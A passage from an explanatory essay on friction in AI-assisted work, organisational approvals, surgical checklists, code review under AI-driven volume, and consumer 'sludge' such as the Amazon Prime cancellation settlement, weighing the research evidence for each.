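The forcing designs also did not improve overall accuracy. The table shows how many ingredients people identified correctly per 100 questions, based on the averages Buçinca and colleagues report. The middle column is approximate because it is calculated by subtraction.

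| | AI wrong (25 questions) | AI right (75 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Suggestion shown at once | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Forcing designs | 7 | 50 | 57 |

People who had to think first rejected more bad advice, but they seem to have rejected some good advice too. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing them to think first would have gained about 2 correct answers per 100 and lost between 4 and 5. It is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

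Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Average trust and preference were slightly lower, but not significantly so. The evidence for a trade-off between popularity and effectiveness comes mostly from a correlation, in which people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could mean the effective designs are unpleasant, or that people who readily follow an AI enjoy using one.

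Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. The two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone, so the benefit differed only on the harder, two-part task.

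The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. Waiting 30 seconds seemed to work about as well as making a decision before seeing the AI's answer, so it is unclear whether the effort or the delay was responsible.

### Separating effort from waiting

*Who Thinks First?* addresses that question with a writing task. Its 398 participants each used summaries of four sources to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text for them from the start.

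A third group began with an assistant that guided them but would not write the essay. Once a language model judged that their own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it, they could switch to an assistant that wrote text. The fourth group had the same two assistants, but each person could switch after as many minutes as a matched person in the third group had needed, regardless of what they had written. Of the 60 people in the fourth group who gained access to the second assistant, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

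Everyone then worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four were sound, and the other four either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| Group | Minutes writing | Minutes judging passages | Prompts sent | Share of essay copied from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 3.4 | 47% |
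| Unlocked by own engagement | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27% |
| Unlocked after a matched wait | 27.6 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 25% |

The groups judged the passages about equally well, with accuracy between 62% and 66% and no significant differences. People in the engagement group found the flaw and identified its type in 44% of the flawed passages, compared with 45% in the waiting group and 38% in the standard chatbot group, but these differences could also be due to chance. When people noticed a flaw, those in the engagement group classified it correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the standard chatbot group. However, that comparison leaves out the flaws people missed, which may have differed between groups.

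People in the engagement group sent more prompts than those in the matched-wait group and judged the passages about three minutes faster, without being less accurate. The two groups spent similar time writing, reported similar effort and copied similar amounts of AI text. Most of the differences from the standard chatbot therefore also appeared with the wait alone.

Even the wait may not explain why both groups copied less. Both had the guiding assistant, which the standard chatbot group did not, and they sent it more than three-quarters of their prompts. That assistant may have given them less to copy. Fewer than half of the people who unlocked the other assistant by their own engagement went on to use it.

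The paper suggests that early thinking gave people a better basis for judging the passages later, which would explain their speed. But the people without AI had done all their own thinking and still took 21 minutes. The comparison between engagement and waiting is also the weakest part of the design. The researchers recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault caused 14 of its 94 members to miss their unlock. The experiment gives some evidence, but not strong evidence, for preferring engagement to a plain wait.

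### Chatbots that ask more of the user

Chen and Gero had 24 people try six chatbots that add effort in more varied ways. Participants wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each of the six, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They then rated how much each text felt like their own. The ordinary chatbot scored 2 out of 5, and some of the six designs raised that rating much more than others.

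| What the chatbot required or did | Rise in ownership rating |
|---|---|
| Replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many | 1.92 |
| Replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Hid the reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| Asked for the user's own tentative answer first | 1.04 |
| Showed the reply only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |

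The design that asks for the user's own answer first most closely matches the earlier forcing designs, but it was the only one of the six that did not significantly improve people's memory of what they had written. Chen and Gero suggest that contributing once at the start isn't enough if the chatbot then supplies a complete text to adopt. Only the design that asked questions and the one that gave a single sentence at a time significantly helped people recognise their exact sentences later, and both left the user to put the paragraph together.

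People took longer on average with each of the six chatbots than without AI. They recalled 88% of what they had written alone, compared with about 78% for the best of the six and 38% for the ordinary chatbot. Someone who mainly wanted to remember a short text and feel that it was theirs would have done better without AI. The study didn't measure the quality of the writing, and better writing could still justify the extra time.

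Some participants satisfied the rules without thinking. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another by pasting in text the chatbot had written earlier.

The chatbot that replied only with questions helped one participant decide what to think about. Another participant already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, which the chatbot did not provide.

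*Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among six designers who used an AI tool to think of products for students. The tool first showed its ideas normally, then with every second word hidden, then one word at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors. One designer came up with ideas while waiting for the words to appear and called the metaphors liberating. Another, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when the tool allowed it, rejected all three kinds of friction as "just annoying".

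The two participants who resisted the metaphors were the same two, out of six, whom the researchers had judged in earlier interviews to have little tolerance for ambiguity. This fits the idea that the people who rely on AI most are the least willing to accept friction. But six people are too few to establish this pattern, and because everyone met the conditions in the same order, some of the resistance may have been due to tiredness.

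### Hints instead of answers at school

Students learn from the effort of working something out. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when AI removes that effort. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, their randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, where nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

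One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to the AI model GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers. Knowledge at Wharton explains that GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers. All three then took an exam without AI.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group, but the GPT Base students scored 17% lower. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

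A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both versions were helping. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but its students' large advantage in practice produced no advantage in the exam, so they could have learned as much from a textbook. Because GPT Tutor combined hints with input from teachers, the trial can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers. Four sessions are too few to show whether students would eventually have learned to use GPT Base more carefully.

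The school trial is the clearest evidence here that an unrestricted answer can be harmful. Students later took an exam on their own, and their results depended heavily on how they had practised. The meal experiment instead measured whether people got the right answer while they could see the AI's suggestion, and the forcing designs barely changed overall accuracy.

### Friction that nobody designed

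People often have to work for an answer even though no designer intended it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and found friction in 49.7% of them. They count anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, such as a vague request, a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. This friction is unintended, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots include deliberate friction.

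In 42% of the conversations with friction, problems on the user's and the model's sides compounded each other, as when a user gave too little detail and the model guessed wrongly. The model alone caused the friction in 39% and the user alone in 19%. Shao and her co-authors classified friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Friction was productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and in 76.8% of cases where they corrected a factual error.

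A user who catches a chatbot's false statement is better off than one who misses it, but usually worse off than one who got a true statement to begin with. The benefit of catching errors is therefore not a reason to have chatbots make more of them. People who challenge a model may also know more about the subject, which would improve their results anyway.

People seem to put in more effort without being made to when more depends on the answer. They used the output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. However, they reworked the output in 52% of the highest-stakes conversations, compared with 60% at the level just below, and more often asked for explanations instead. If that means they were less able to improve the output themselves, a forcing step might add the most in those conversations.

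All of these figures depend on labels that a language model assigned. For each question about the conversations, Shao and colleagues first compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another dataset, and the labels agreed 56% of the time. They then rewrote the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten. Because they used those same conversations to improve the instructions, the perfect match doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new ones. They couldn't check the labels on Claude.ai conversations directly, because they saw only grouped results to protect users' privacy. The model also judged from the conversation alone whether friction had led to learning, whereas the Turkish students sat an exam.

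### Whether people will accept the extra effort

The main practical objection is that people dislike the designs that help them. A company that chooses features by user ratings or by how much people use the product will tend to drop these designs even if they work.

The evidence that people dislike the extra effort is mixed. People found all six of Chen and Gero's chatbots more frustrating than the ordinary one. But in *Who Thinks First?*, people who had to engage first reported more effort than those with the standard chatbot (5.15 compared with 4.47 out of 7) and no significant increase in frustration or disruption. One likely reason is that they had to work out a position and an argument, which an essay needs anyway, whereas holding down four keys isn't part of writing a paragraph.

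Pointing people to the places that need checking may also take less time than slowing them down everywhere. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes a test by Renée Richardson Gosline and a team at the consulting firm Accenture, in which employees used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. A medium amount of highlighting made them examine the text more closely without taking much longer.

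The objection also depends on the designs helping, which users sometimes have good reason to doubt. In the meal experiment, people found the system more complex under the forcing designs and got almost the same number of answers right as with the simpler version. They would have been sensible to prefer the simpler version unless the AI's errors were especially harmful.

A harder problem is that people can switch to another chatbot. *Who Thinks First?* blocked copying and pasting between the essay and other windows to discourage participants from doing so. A company that sells a chatbot can't restrict its customers this way, and it may lose them to a competitor if it adds a demanding step. A school or an employer has more control because it can require people to use the version that gives hints, at least in the classroom or on work computers.

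Optional friction avoids driving people away. For example, ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, takes users through a problem step by step, and they can turn it off. Participants in Chen and Gero's study also wanted to switch between questions and direct help as they worked. The drawback, as with delays that people choose for themselves, is that people who would benefit from the friction can avoid it. A student who wants to learn will turn Study Mode on, but the designer who copied the AI's ideas word for word probably would not.

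An organisation that can require the extra step still needs to know whether it works, and ratings are a poor measure of that. It could mix answers it knows are wrong into a training exercise, then count how many of them people accept and how many correct answers they reject. If the aim is learning, it could give people a similar task a week later without the AI.

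## Approvals and reviews inside organisations

An employer can require steps that a chatbot company can't impose on its customers. One of the most common is approval, where an employee must get another person to agree before spending money, hiring someone or changing a program. The reviewer may catch a mistake, but the work has to wait, the reviewer loses time, and the employee may take less care because someone else will check.

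### Making the wrong things harder

In *The Friction Project*, Sutton and Rao argue that leaders should make the right things easier and the wrong things harder. According to McDowell (2026), Rao wants leaders to make curiosity and generosity easy, and overconfidence and short-sightedness hard.

Sutton's favourite example of good friction, in strategy+business' *Jargon monoxide, friction fixers, and the meeting*, is an approval rule for job interviews at Google. When Laszlo Bock took over human resources, staff often interviewed a candidate eight, 12 or 15 times before making an offer, and in some cases 25 times. Bock required his written permission for more than four interviews, and the number fell considerably. An extra interview had taken little of the requester's time, because candidates and colleagues spent most of the hours involved. Having to write to an executive vice president gave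 the requester a reason to consider whether the interview was necessary.

Most of Sutton and Rao's evidence is cases like this one and conversations with managers. The cases are useful for ideas, but they rarely include a comparison group or measure all the important outcomes. For example, Bock's rule reduced the number of interviews, but Sutton doesn't report whether Google hired equally good people afterwards. In another case, 60 employees of the software company Asana rated their regular meetings by importance and effort, then dropped or shortened some. Each saved about four hours a month on average, which is a benefit only if the lost meeting time was worth less than what they did instead.

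Sutton and Rao also draw on experiments by other researchers, especially for their claim that people solve problems by adding things. In *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (2021), Gabrielle Adams and colleagues asked people to improve objects, texts and plans, and found that they often missed solutions that removed something. The finding supports the idea that organisations accumulate unnecessary steps, but it doesn't show which steps are unnecessary.

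Rao also argues that senior people keep adding requirements because their rank shields them from the inconvenience. Kim (2024) describes a campaign at Hawaii Pacific Health in which doctors and nurses reported pointless tasks, including a mouse click that took up 1,700 hours of nurses' time every month. An executive who never used that screen would have had little reason to notice the problem.

An executive's order may not be enough to remove such burdens. Dropbox's chief executive told staff not to hold meetings without a clear owner and purpose, but a couple of weeks later he told Sutton and Rao that the problem was worse than ever. Rao blames incentives, because employees attend to be seen by the boss and organisers gain status when many people come. Bock's rule may have worked better because it required a specific person's permission each time.

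### One-way and two-way decisions

Managers who can't tell in advance which decisions are wrong can instead match the amount of review to how hard a decision is to reverse. Jeff Bezos proposed this rule in his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015. He called decisions that a company can't easily reverse "one-way doors" and said they deserve slow and careful consultation. He thought most decisions were "two-way doors", which can be reversed, and that individuals or small groups with good judgement should make them quickly. He warned that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them cautious and less inventive.

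Sutton gives similar advice about reorganising a company. If leaders can easily reverse a change and its failure wouldn't endanger the company, they should try it, but a bet that could cripple the company calls for heavy analysis. His version adds the size of the possible loss, which matters because a reversible decision can still do great harm before anyone reverses it:

cost of a mistake = harm per hour × hours until someone reverses it + cost of reversing it

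Suppose engineers can undo any software change with the same free command, but usually need two hours to notice a fault and run the command. A fault that loses $200 an hour on a gift-wrapping page would cost $400, while one that loses $2 million an hour at the checkout would cost $4 million. Both changes are technically two-way decisions, but only the checkout change justifies an hour of a colleague's time to review it beforehand.

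The rule also depends on who classifies the decision, because an employee who wants a quick answer has a reason to call it reversible. Some decisions become harder to reverse over time, such as when one team adopts a data format as a trial and ten others then build on it. For these, scheduling a second review may be more useful than a long review at the start.

Bezos's evidence for his rule is his experience at one very successful company. He acknowledged in the letter that there may be survivorship bias, since companies that make irreversible decisions carelessly tend to fail before they become large. Large companies may therefore look too cautious partly because the careless ones have failed.

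### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies require a manager or a committee outside the development team, called a change advisory board, to approve changes to software that customers are using. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that is now part of Google, has surveyed software teams about this for years. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim report the results in their 2018 book, *Accelerate*. They measured speed by how often teams released changes and how long each change took to reach users, and stability by the share of changes that failed and how long teams took to restore service.

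Teams that needed outside approval were slower to deliver changes, released them less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by a colleague, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear link with performance. DORA's 2019 report similarly found that organisations with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and it found no sign that formal approval reduced the failure rate.

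One plausible reason is that a board knows less about the code than the people who wrote it, so it can check the paperwork more easily than the change. Slow approval may also encourage teams to combine many changes into one release. If a release with 20 changes fails, engineers have to work out which one caused the problem, which takes longer than undoing a single change.

But these are correlations between survey answers, so they don't establish that approval boards are useless. A company may create a board because its software is old and fragile, or because a bad outage frightened its managers. If its changes would otherwise have failed more often than other companies', an equal failure rate could mean that the board is helping. The failure rate also counts a small fault and a disaster equally, so it might not show the benefit of a board that prevents only disasters. And respondents estimate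 their own teams' figures, so people who resent a slow process may describe everything about it more harshly.

The surveys cast doubt on whether the benefits of outside approval outweigh the delays. A company could learn more by randomly sending half of its medium-risk changes to the board and giving the rest only a colleague's review, then comparing delays and the total harm from failures.

### Checklists in surgery

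A surgical checklist takes only a minute or two, and researchers can measure its effect on deaths and complications. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight countries. Before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, the surgical team stops to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

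Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) used records of more than 200,000 operations to compare the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
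| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of the difference. The eight hospitals had joined a study, and local teams trained the staff. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and they reported almost perfect compliance. But a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing their hands, and the hospital will report the same compliance as if the team had talked through the checklist. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, so the hospitals may have had fewer preventable deaths.

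Alternatively, the first study may have overstated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals, or staff knowing that researchers were watching, could account for some of the fall. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures tracked rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems too small a change to have halved deaths by itself.

Arvid Haugen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in a Norwegian trial, published in 2015, by randomising the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been due to chance. The checklist therefore probably helps where teams use it properly. Ontario's results are a better guide to the effect of requiring hospitals to report that they use it.

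### When a second person adds information

A checklist prompts people who are already doing the work, whereas an approval brings in someone else. Whether that helps depends on how many errors the second person catches and how much less careful the first person becomes. If the author of a piece of work catches a share a of their own errors, and the reviewer catches a share r of the rest, then:

share of errors left = (1 − a) × (1 − r)

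In the following invented example, the author catches 80% of errors when working alone.

| | Author catches | Reviewer catches of the rest | Errors left per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 80% | – | 20 |
| Author stays as careful | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Author relaxes | 60% | 50% | 20 |
| Author relaxes, reviewer skims | 60% | 10% | 36 |

In the third row, the company pays for a reviewer and gains nothing. In the last row, each person relies on the other, and more errors get through than when one person had sole responsibility. A manager who counted the errors reviewers catch would miss this, because the reviewer catches 20 errors in the third row and only 10 in the second.

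The value of a review depends on whether the reviewer can see what the author missed. A security specialist may notice a flaw in code that its author has read five times. A second engineer who learned the system from the same faulty manual will probably repeat the author's mistake.

Relative ability matters too. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to detect a faint visual target and discuss the cases where they disagreed. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member alone, but when one person was much better than the other, the pair did worse than that person alone.

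Adding a second person does not guarantee that a team will avoid relying too much on automation. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) studied people performing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Two-person crews followed the wrong advice and missed the unreported problems about as often as people working alone.

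The evidence on drug checks is mixed. In a 2018 trial, Amy Douglass and colleagues gave nurses a simulated patient and planted two medication errors. Pairs of nurses detected the errors more often than single nurses did, but most pairs missed the one that required them to recalculate a dose. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses on children's wards and found no clear link between compulsory double-checks and fewer errors. Nearly all of those checks were not truly independent, because the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer.

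Companies also require two signatures to prevent dishonesty, expecting the second person to restrain the first rather than add information. Jan Schickora tested this in *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (2011), with a game in which officials could accept a bribe that harmed others. Officials who decided in pairs were more corrupt than those who decided alone. Their messages showed that partners tended to be persuaded by arguments about profit. The partners had the same financial interest, which a company can avoid by choosing a second signatory who gains nothing from the payment.

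A company that wants its second reviewer to add information can ask for their judgement before showing them the first reviewer's. It can also give each reviewer a different question, so that one confirms the amount of a payment and the other phones the supplier to confirm the account. If both just glance at the same form and sign it, neither is responsible for catching a particular error.

### Amazon's "controlled friction"

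In March 2026, Amazon reportedly added approvals to its software process. According to the Financial Times, its retail website had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's technology, wrote in a note that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop (CNBC, cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

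According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV described, the policy would last 90 days and cover about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers would have to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that applies the company's reliability rules. The documents reportedly attributed 120,000 lost orders to an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million to another on 5 March.

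The main dispute is about AI. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that a document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior colleagues to approve their AI-assisted changes.

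Amazon rejects much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none involved AI-written code, and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. According to the company, the incidents did not involve its cloud business, AWS. Press reports had linked a separate AWS interruption to the AI coding tool Kiro.

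The two accounts are partly compatible, because the rule requiring two reviewers for every change to 335 critical systems applies whether or not AI was used. Amazon's objections, as reported in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, concern the role of AI, the purpose of the meeting and the approval of AI-assisted work, not the reset itself. The accounts still conflict over how much AI contributed to the outages, and outsiders can't settle that without the full incident records.

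It is also unclear how much a second reviewer would have helped. According to the documents NDTV describes, the 5 March outage followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process. A hard stop that blocks unapproved releases can catch a change that bypasses review, but a second reviewer can't. In the incident with the outdated wiki, a reviewer who trusted the same page might have approved the same mistake. Amazon said in its statement that its systems let one engineering team's error have a wider effect than it should have, which is a reason to limit how far a faulty change can spread as well as to check it beforehand.

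Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results from the 90 days. Even a fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because the company started the policy after an unusually bad week and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. Amazon could have learned more by introducing the rule on some of the 335 systems first and comparing them with the rest. *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Amazon's engineering guidelines from October 2026 call counts of code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed" when managers separate them from results.

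### When reviewers become the scarce resource

NDTV also reports that AI has let Amazon's engineers release more code, which has caused problems for its review process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much better data on this from another company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

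He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase. In a comparison that removed changes affecting the whole company, AI use accounted for an increase by a factor of about 1.46, but the researchers are less sure of the exact size because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

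The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of the change for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

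| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this estimate, reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. AI tools made up for much of the missing human review, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

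He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed dropped slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One interpretation is that many of the lost human reviews had caught very little, so the company saved time with little harm to quality. But these measures don't cover outages, undiscovered security flaws, or code that will be hard to change in two years. Reviews also teach colleagues how the code works, and an author may take more care when they expect a person to read it, even if that person only clicks "approve".

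Changes to open-source projects often get little human attention too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied a sample of changes that people wrote with AI and found that 79% of the merged changes had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Developers with little prior ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although unfamiliar contributors would seem to need more checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and comments per line fell for changes of every kind.

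Using AI to review code doesn't seem to solve the problem of review volume by itself. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses. Developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This is a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may have been the quickest to adopt AI. The tools may still have changed what reviewers look for, since 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards questions such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

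Developers rated moving work back to code authors among the most helpful strategies. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to run an AI review and fix the problems it finds before they ask a colleague to review the code. Like a deposit for bug reports, this puts some of the burden on the person who creates the work, but it can also improve the code. The requirement adds less if authors let an AI agent make the corrections and never read the result.

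A company can also spend more of its review time on the riskiest changes. Suppose a team has 50 hours a month to review 300 changes, which is ten minutes each. If 30 of the changes affect payments or delete customer data, the team could spend an hour on each of those and still have more than four minutes for each of the others. Authors may understate the risk of their changes to avoid the longer review, so the team should pick a few supposedly minor changes at random and examine them just as closely. If those contain serious faults, the team is sorting its changes badly or needs more reviewers.

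## Friction that harms the people who face it

A company that reviews its own work badly loses its own time and money. When an organisation makes customers or citizens go through a needless step, they lose time and money, and the organisation may profit from it.

### What counts as sludge

Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the word sludge, have defined it in different ways. In his 2018 editorial, Thaler described it as "nudging for evil", and he told Quartz for its article *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* that its two defining characteristics were "Friction and bad intentions". In the 2021 edition of *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein called it "nasty stuff that makes it more difficult to make wise choices", with no mention of intent.

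Sunstein's definition of sludge as excessive or unjustified friction also ignores motive. But Newall points out that in his 2021 book on sludge, Sunstein uses the word more loosely, for friction that separates people from what they want, and so has to allow for sludge that does good. Newall would apply the word to anything that makes people worse off by their own judgement, even without friction. One of his examples is a menu of suggested monthly deposit limits on gambling sites, some as high as £100,000. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a former British government unit, replaced the menu with a blank box, gamblers' limits fell by 40% on average.

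| Case | Friction with bad intent | People worse off | Excessive friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company makes cancelling slow to keep subscribers paying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An official writes a confusing benefit form by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gambling site suggests very high deposit limits | No | Yes | No |

The confusing form is the best argument against requiring bad intent for something to count as sludge, because applicants lose just as much whether or not the official meant to deter them. Thaler seems to have moved away from requiring it. In a Freakonomics interview, he blamed badly designed doors on incompetence and didn't object when the host called them physical sludge. Intent still matters when deciding whether to punish someone. The gambling menu also does harm, but it doesn't make anything harder to do, so calling it sludge would blur the word's connection with friction.

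*Administrative Burden*, a 2018 book by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, covers a related problem in government. It divides the burdens people face into learning costs, such as finding out whether they qualify; compliance costs, such as filling in forms and waiting; and psychological costs, such as stress and stigma. A burden can be justified, for example if a form prevents fraud, so only some burdens are sludge. Separating the costs is useful because reducing one may not reduce another. For example, a shorter form doesn't help someone who doesn't know they need to fill it in.

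### Cancelling Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over its Prime subscription. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their consent and designed the cancellation process to stop them leaving. Customers had to find the process, then click through several pages that offered a discount, invited them to turn off automatic renewal, or let them change their minds.

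According to the FTC's complaint, as Quartz reports, joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. A button labelled "End Membership" only started this process, according to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*.

Six clicks take perhaps a minute, and Prime cost $14.99 a month, so almost anyone who wanted to leave had good reason to finish. Yet Vice also cites internal documents, obtained by Insider, showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. That figure doesn't separate people who gave up from people who accepted a discount they were happy with. The FTC makes a more telling allegation, that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler designs because these would have hurt the company's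 profits.

Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, consisting of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* reports that Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and the company told PBS that it had always followed the law. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The refunds therefore average about $43 per person, or just under three months of Prime. The 35 million includes people who never meant to join, so it doesn't measure how many people the cancellation process delayed.

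Inside Retail notes that Amazon takes in $2.5 billion in sales about every 33 hours. Sales aren't profit, but the comparison suggests that the changes Amazon had to make may matter more than the $2.5 billion payment. Customers must now be able to cancel the same way they signed up, and cancelling can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming.

### What the law requires of other companies

That order binds only Amazon. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule for subscriptions generally, which would have required cancelling to be at least as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before its main provisions were to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the rule itself was a good one.

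The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for public comments. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the agency could now propose a rule or take no further action. To show that the problem is growing, the FTC cites a rise in complaints about subscriptions and similar plans, from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026). But complaints may also have risen because people bought more subscriptions or became more willing to complain.

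The FTC can still sue under an older law that requires a "simple" way to cancel online subscriptions. Mondaq's *I'm Not Dead Yet* notes that this law doesn't define "simple", so companies learn what counts partly from lawsuits. The FTC brought another against Toast in autumn 2026, over alleged hidden fees and subscription practices (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Blog Updates*, 2026). Some local rules are clearer. From 1 October 2026, New York City requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

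The European Union has a narrower rule. Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online function for withdrawing from the contract. This makes it easier to use the existing right to withdraw, usually within 14 days, but it doesn't help someone who wants to end a subscription after a year. National law may cover that case. Germany, for example, has required a cancellation button for most online subscriptions since July 2022.

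### Reporting work hours in Arkansas

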